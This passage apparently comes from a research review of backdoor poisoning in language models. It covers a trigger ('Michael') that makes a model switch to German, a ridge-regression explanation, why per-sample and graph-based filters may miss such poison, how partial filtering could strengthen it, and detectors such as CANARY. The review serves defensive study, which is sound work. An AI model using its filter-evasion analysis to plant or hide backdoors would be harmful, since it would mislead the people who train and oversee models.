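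They suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits data while penalising large weights. The poisoned examples always pair the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the trigger (the name Michael), so the model could associate German with either. If it associates German with the task, the behaviour won't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or any influence towards German, which leaves only the trigger to associate with German.

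A two-weight example illustrates this, with *a* as the weight on the task and *b* as the weight on the trigger. Fitting the poisoned examples requires a + b to be about 1. If the penalty is a² + 9b², it is smallest at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so a conversation that mentions Michael gets a score of only 0.1. Adding enough clean examples to the same poisoned ones forces *a* close to zero, so *b* has to be close to 1.

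Real networks are much more complicated, and Clarke and colleagues offer the regression only as a possible explanation. But it fits two of their other findings. The effect disappeared when they removed the trigger from the poisoned lists, and it was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format.

It may also explain why clean data weakened Phantom Transfer. The standard version of that attack has no trigger, so when clean examples contradict the behaviour, the model has no cue to associate it with.

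### Scores for single samples

A score based only on a sample's own content is the same for the 5,000 lists whether they are harmless or part of a working backdoor. Training a trial model on one contributor's data at a time also gives the same result in both cases. A company could test a batch this way, find no change in the model's behaviour, and then create the backdoor by merging the batch with everyone else's data.

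Graph scores take other samples into account, but they measure distance. An outside encoder might place the poisoned lists randomly among the clean ones, because all of them are lists of numbers. With 5,000 poisoned lists out of 105,000 in total and k = 20, a poisoned list would then have about one poisoned neighbour on average. The clean lists that activate the backdoor would also surround the poisoned ones and make them look ordinary.

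If the encoder responds strongly to the name Michael, the poisoned lists might instead form a dense group, and a few confirmed examples could be good seeds for PPR. Clarke and colleagues did not test any detector of this kind. Their result shows that a sample's score can't be used to measure the harm it will do, but it doesn't show that the samples are impossible to find.

Partial filtering is also harder to judge. With 30,000 examples in total, the German rate was 0% when all were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A filter that reduced the poisoned share from nearly all to about a third could therefore make the backdoor stronger. This is an inference, because the researchers varied the mixture without running a filter. Few real datasets are mostly poisoned, but this effect could still occur if the attacker supplies most of the examples of one narrow task.

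Sun and colleagues' influence graph covers the whole training set, but no one seems to have tested it on poison that works only in combination with clean data.

### Checking the trained model

A defender can also look for changes in the finished model, which doesn't require the poisoned samples to stand out. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models directly about their favourite things and loyalties, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged the attacked models in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of its evaluations. When the attack needed a trigger, GPT-5 flagged the four attacked models in 0% to 80% of evaluations, depending on the model, and the clean model in 10%.

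*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning, using 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into separate features, helps remove changes that only reflect writing style. When 1% of the fine-tuning data was harmful medical advice, CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. Parekh claims this result for four model architectures in the abstract, but the detailed results at 1% are for one model with half a billion parameters. When 5% of the data was harmful, three of the four reached an AUC of at least 0.95. CANARY gave no signal when Parekh trained the model on a harmless change of persona. This helps avoid false alarms but suggests that CANARY might miss a shift in sentiment like the one in Phantom Transfer. It also can't identify which training samples caused a change.
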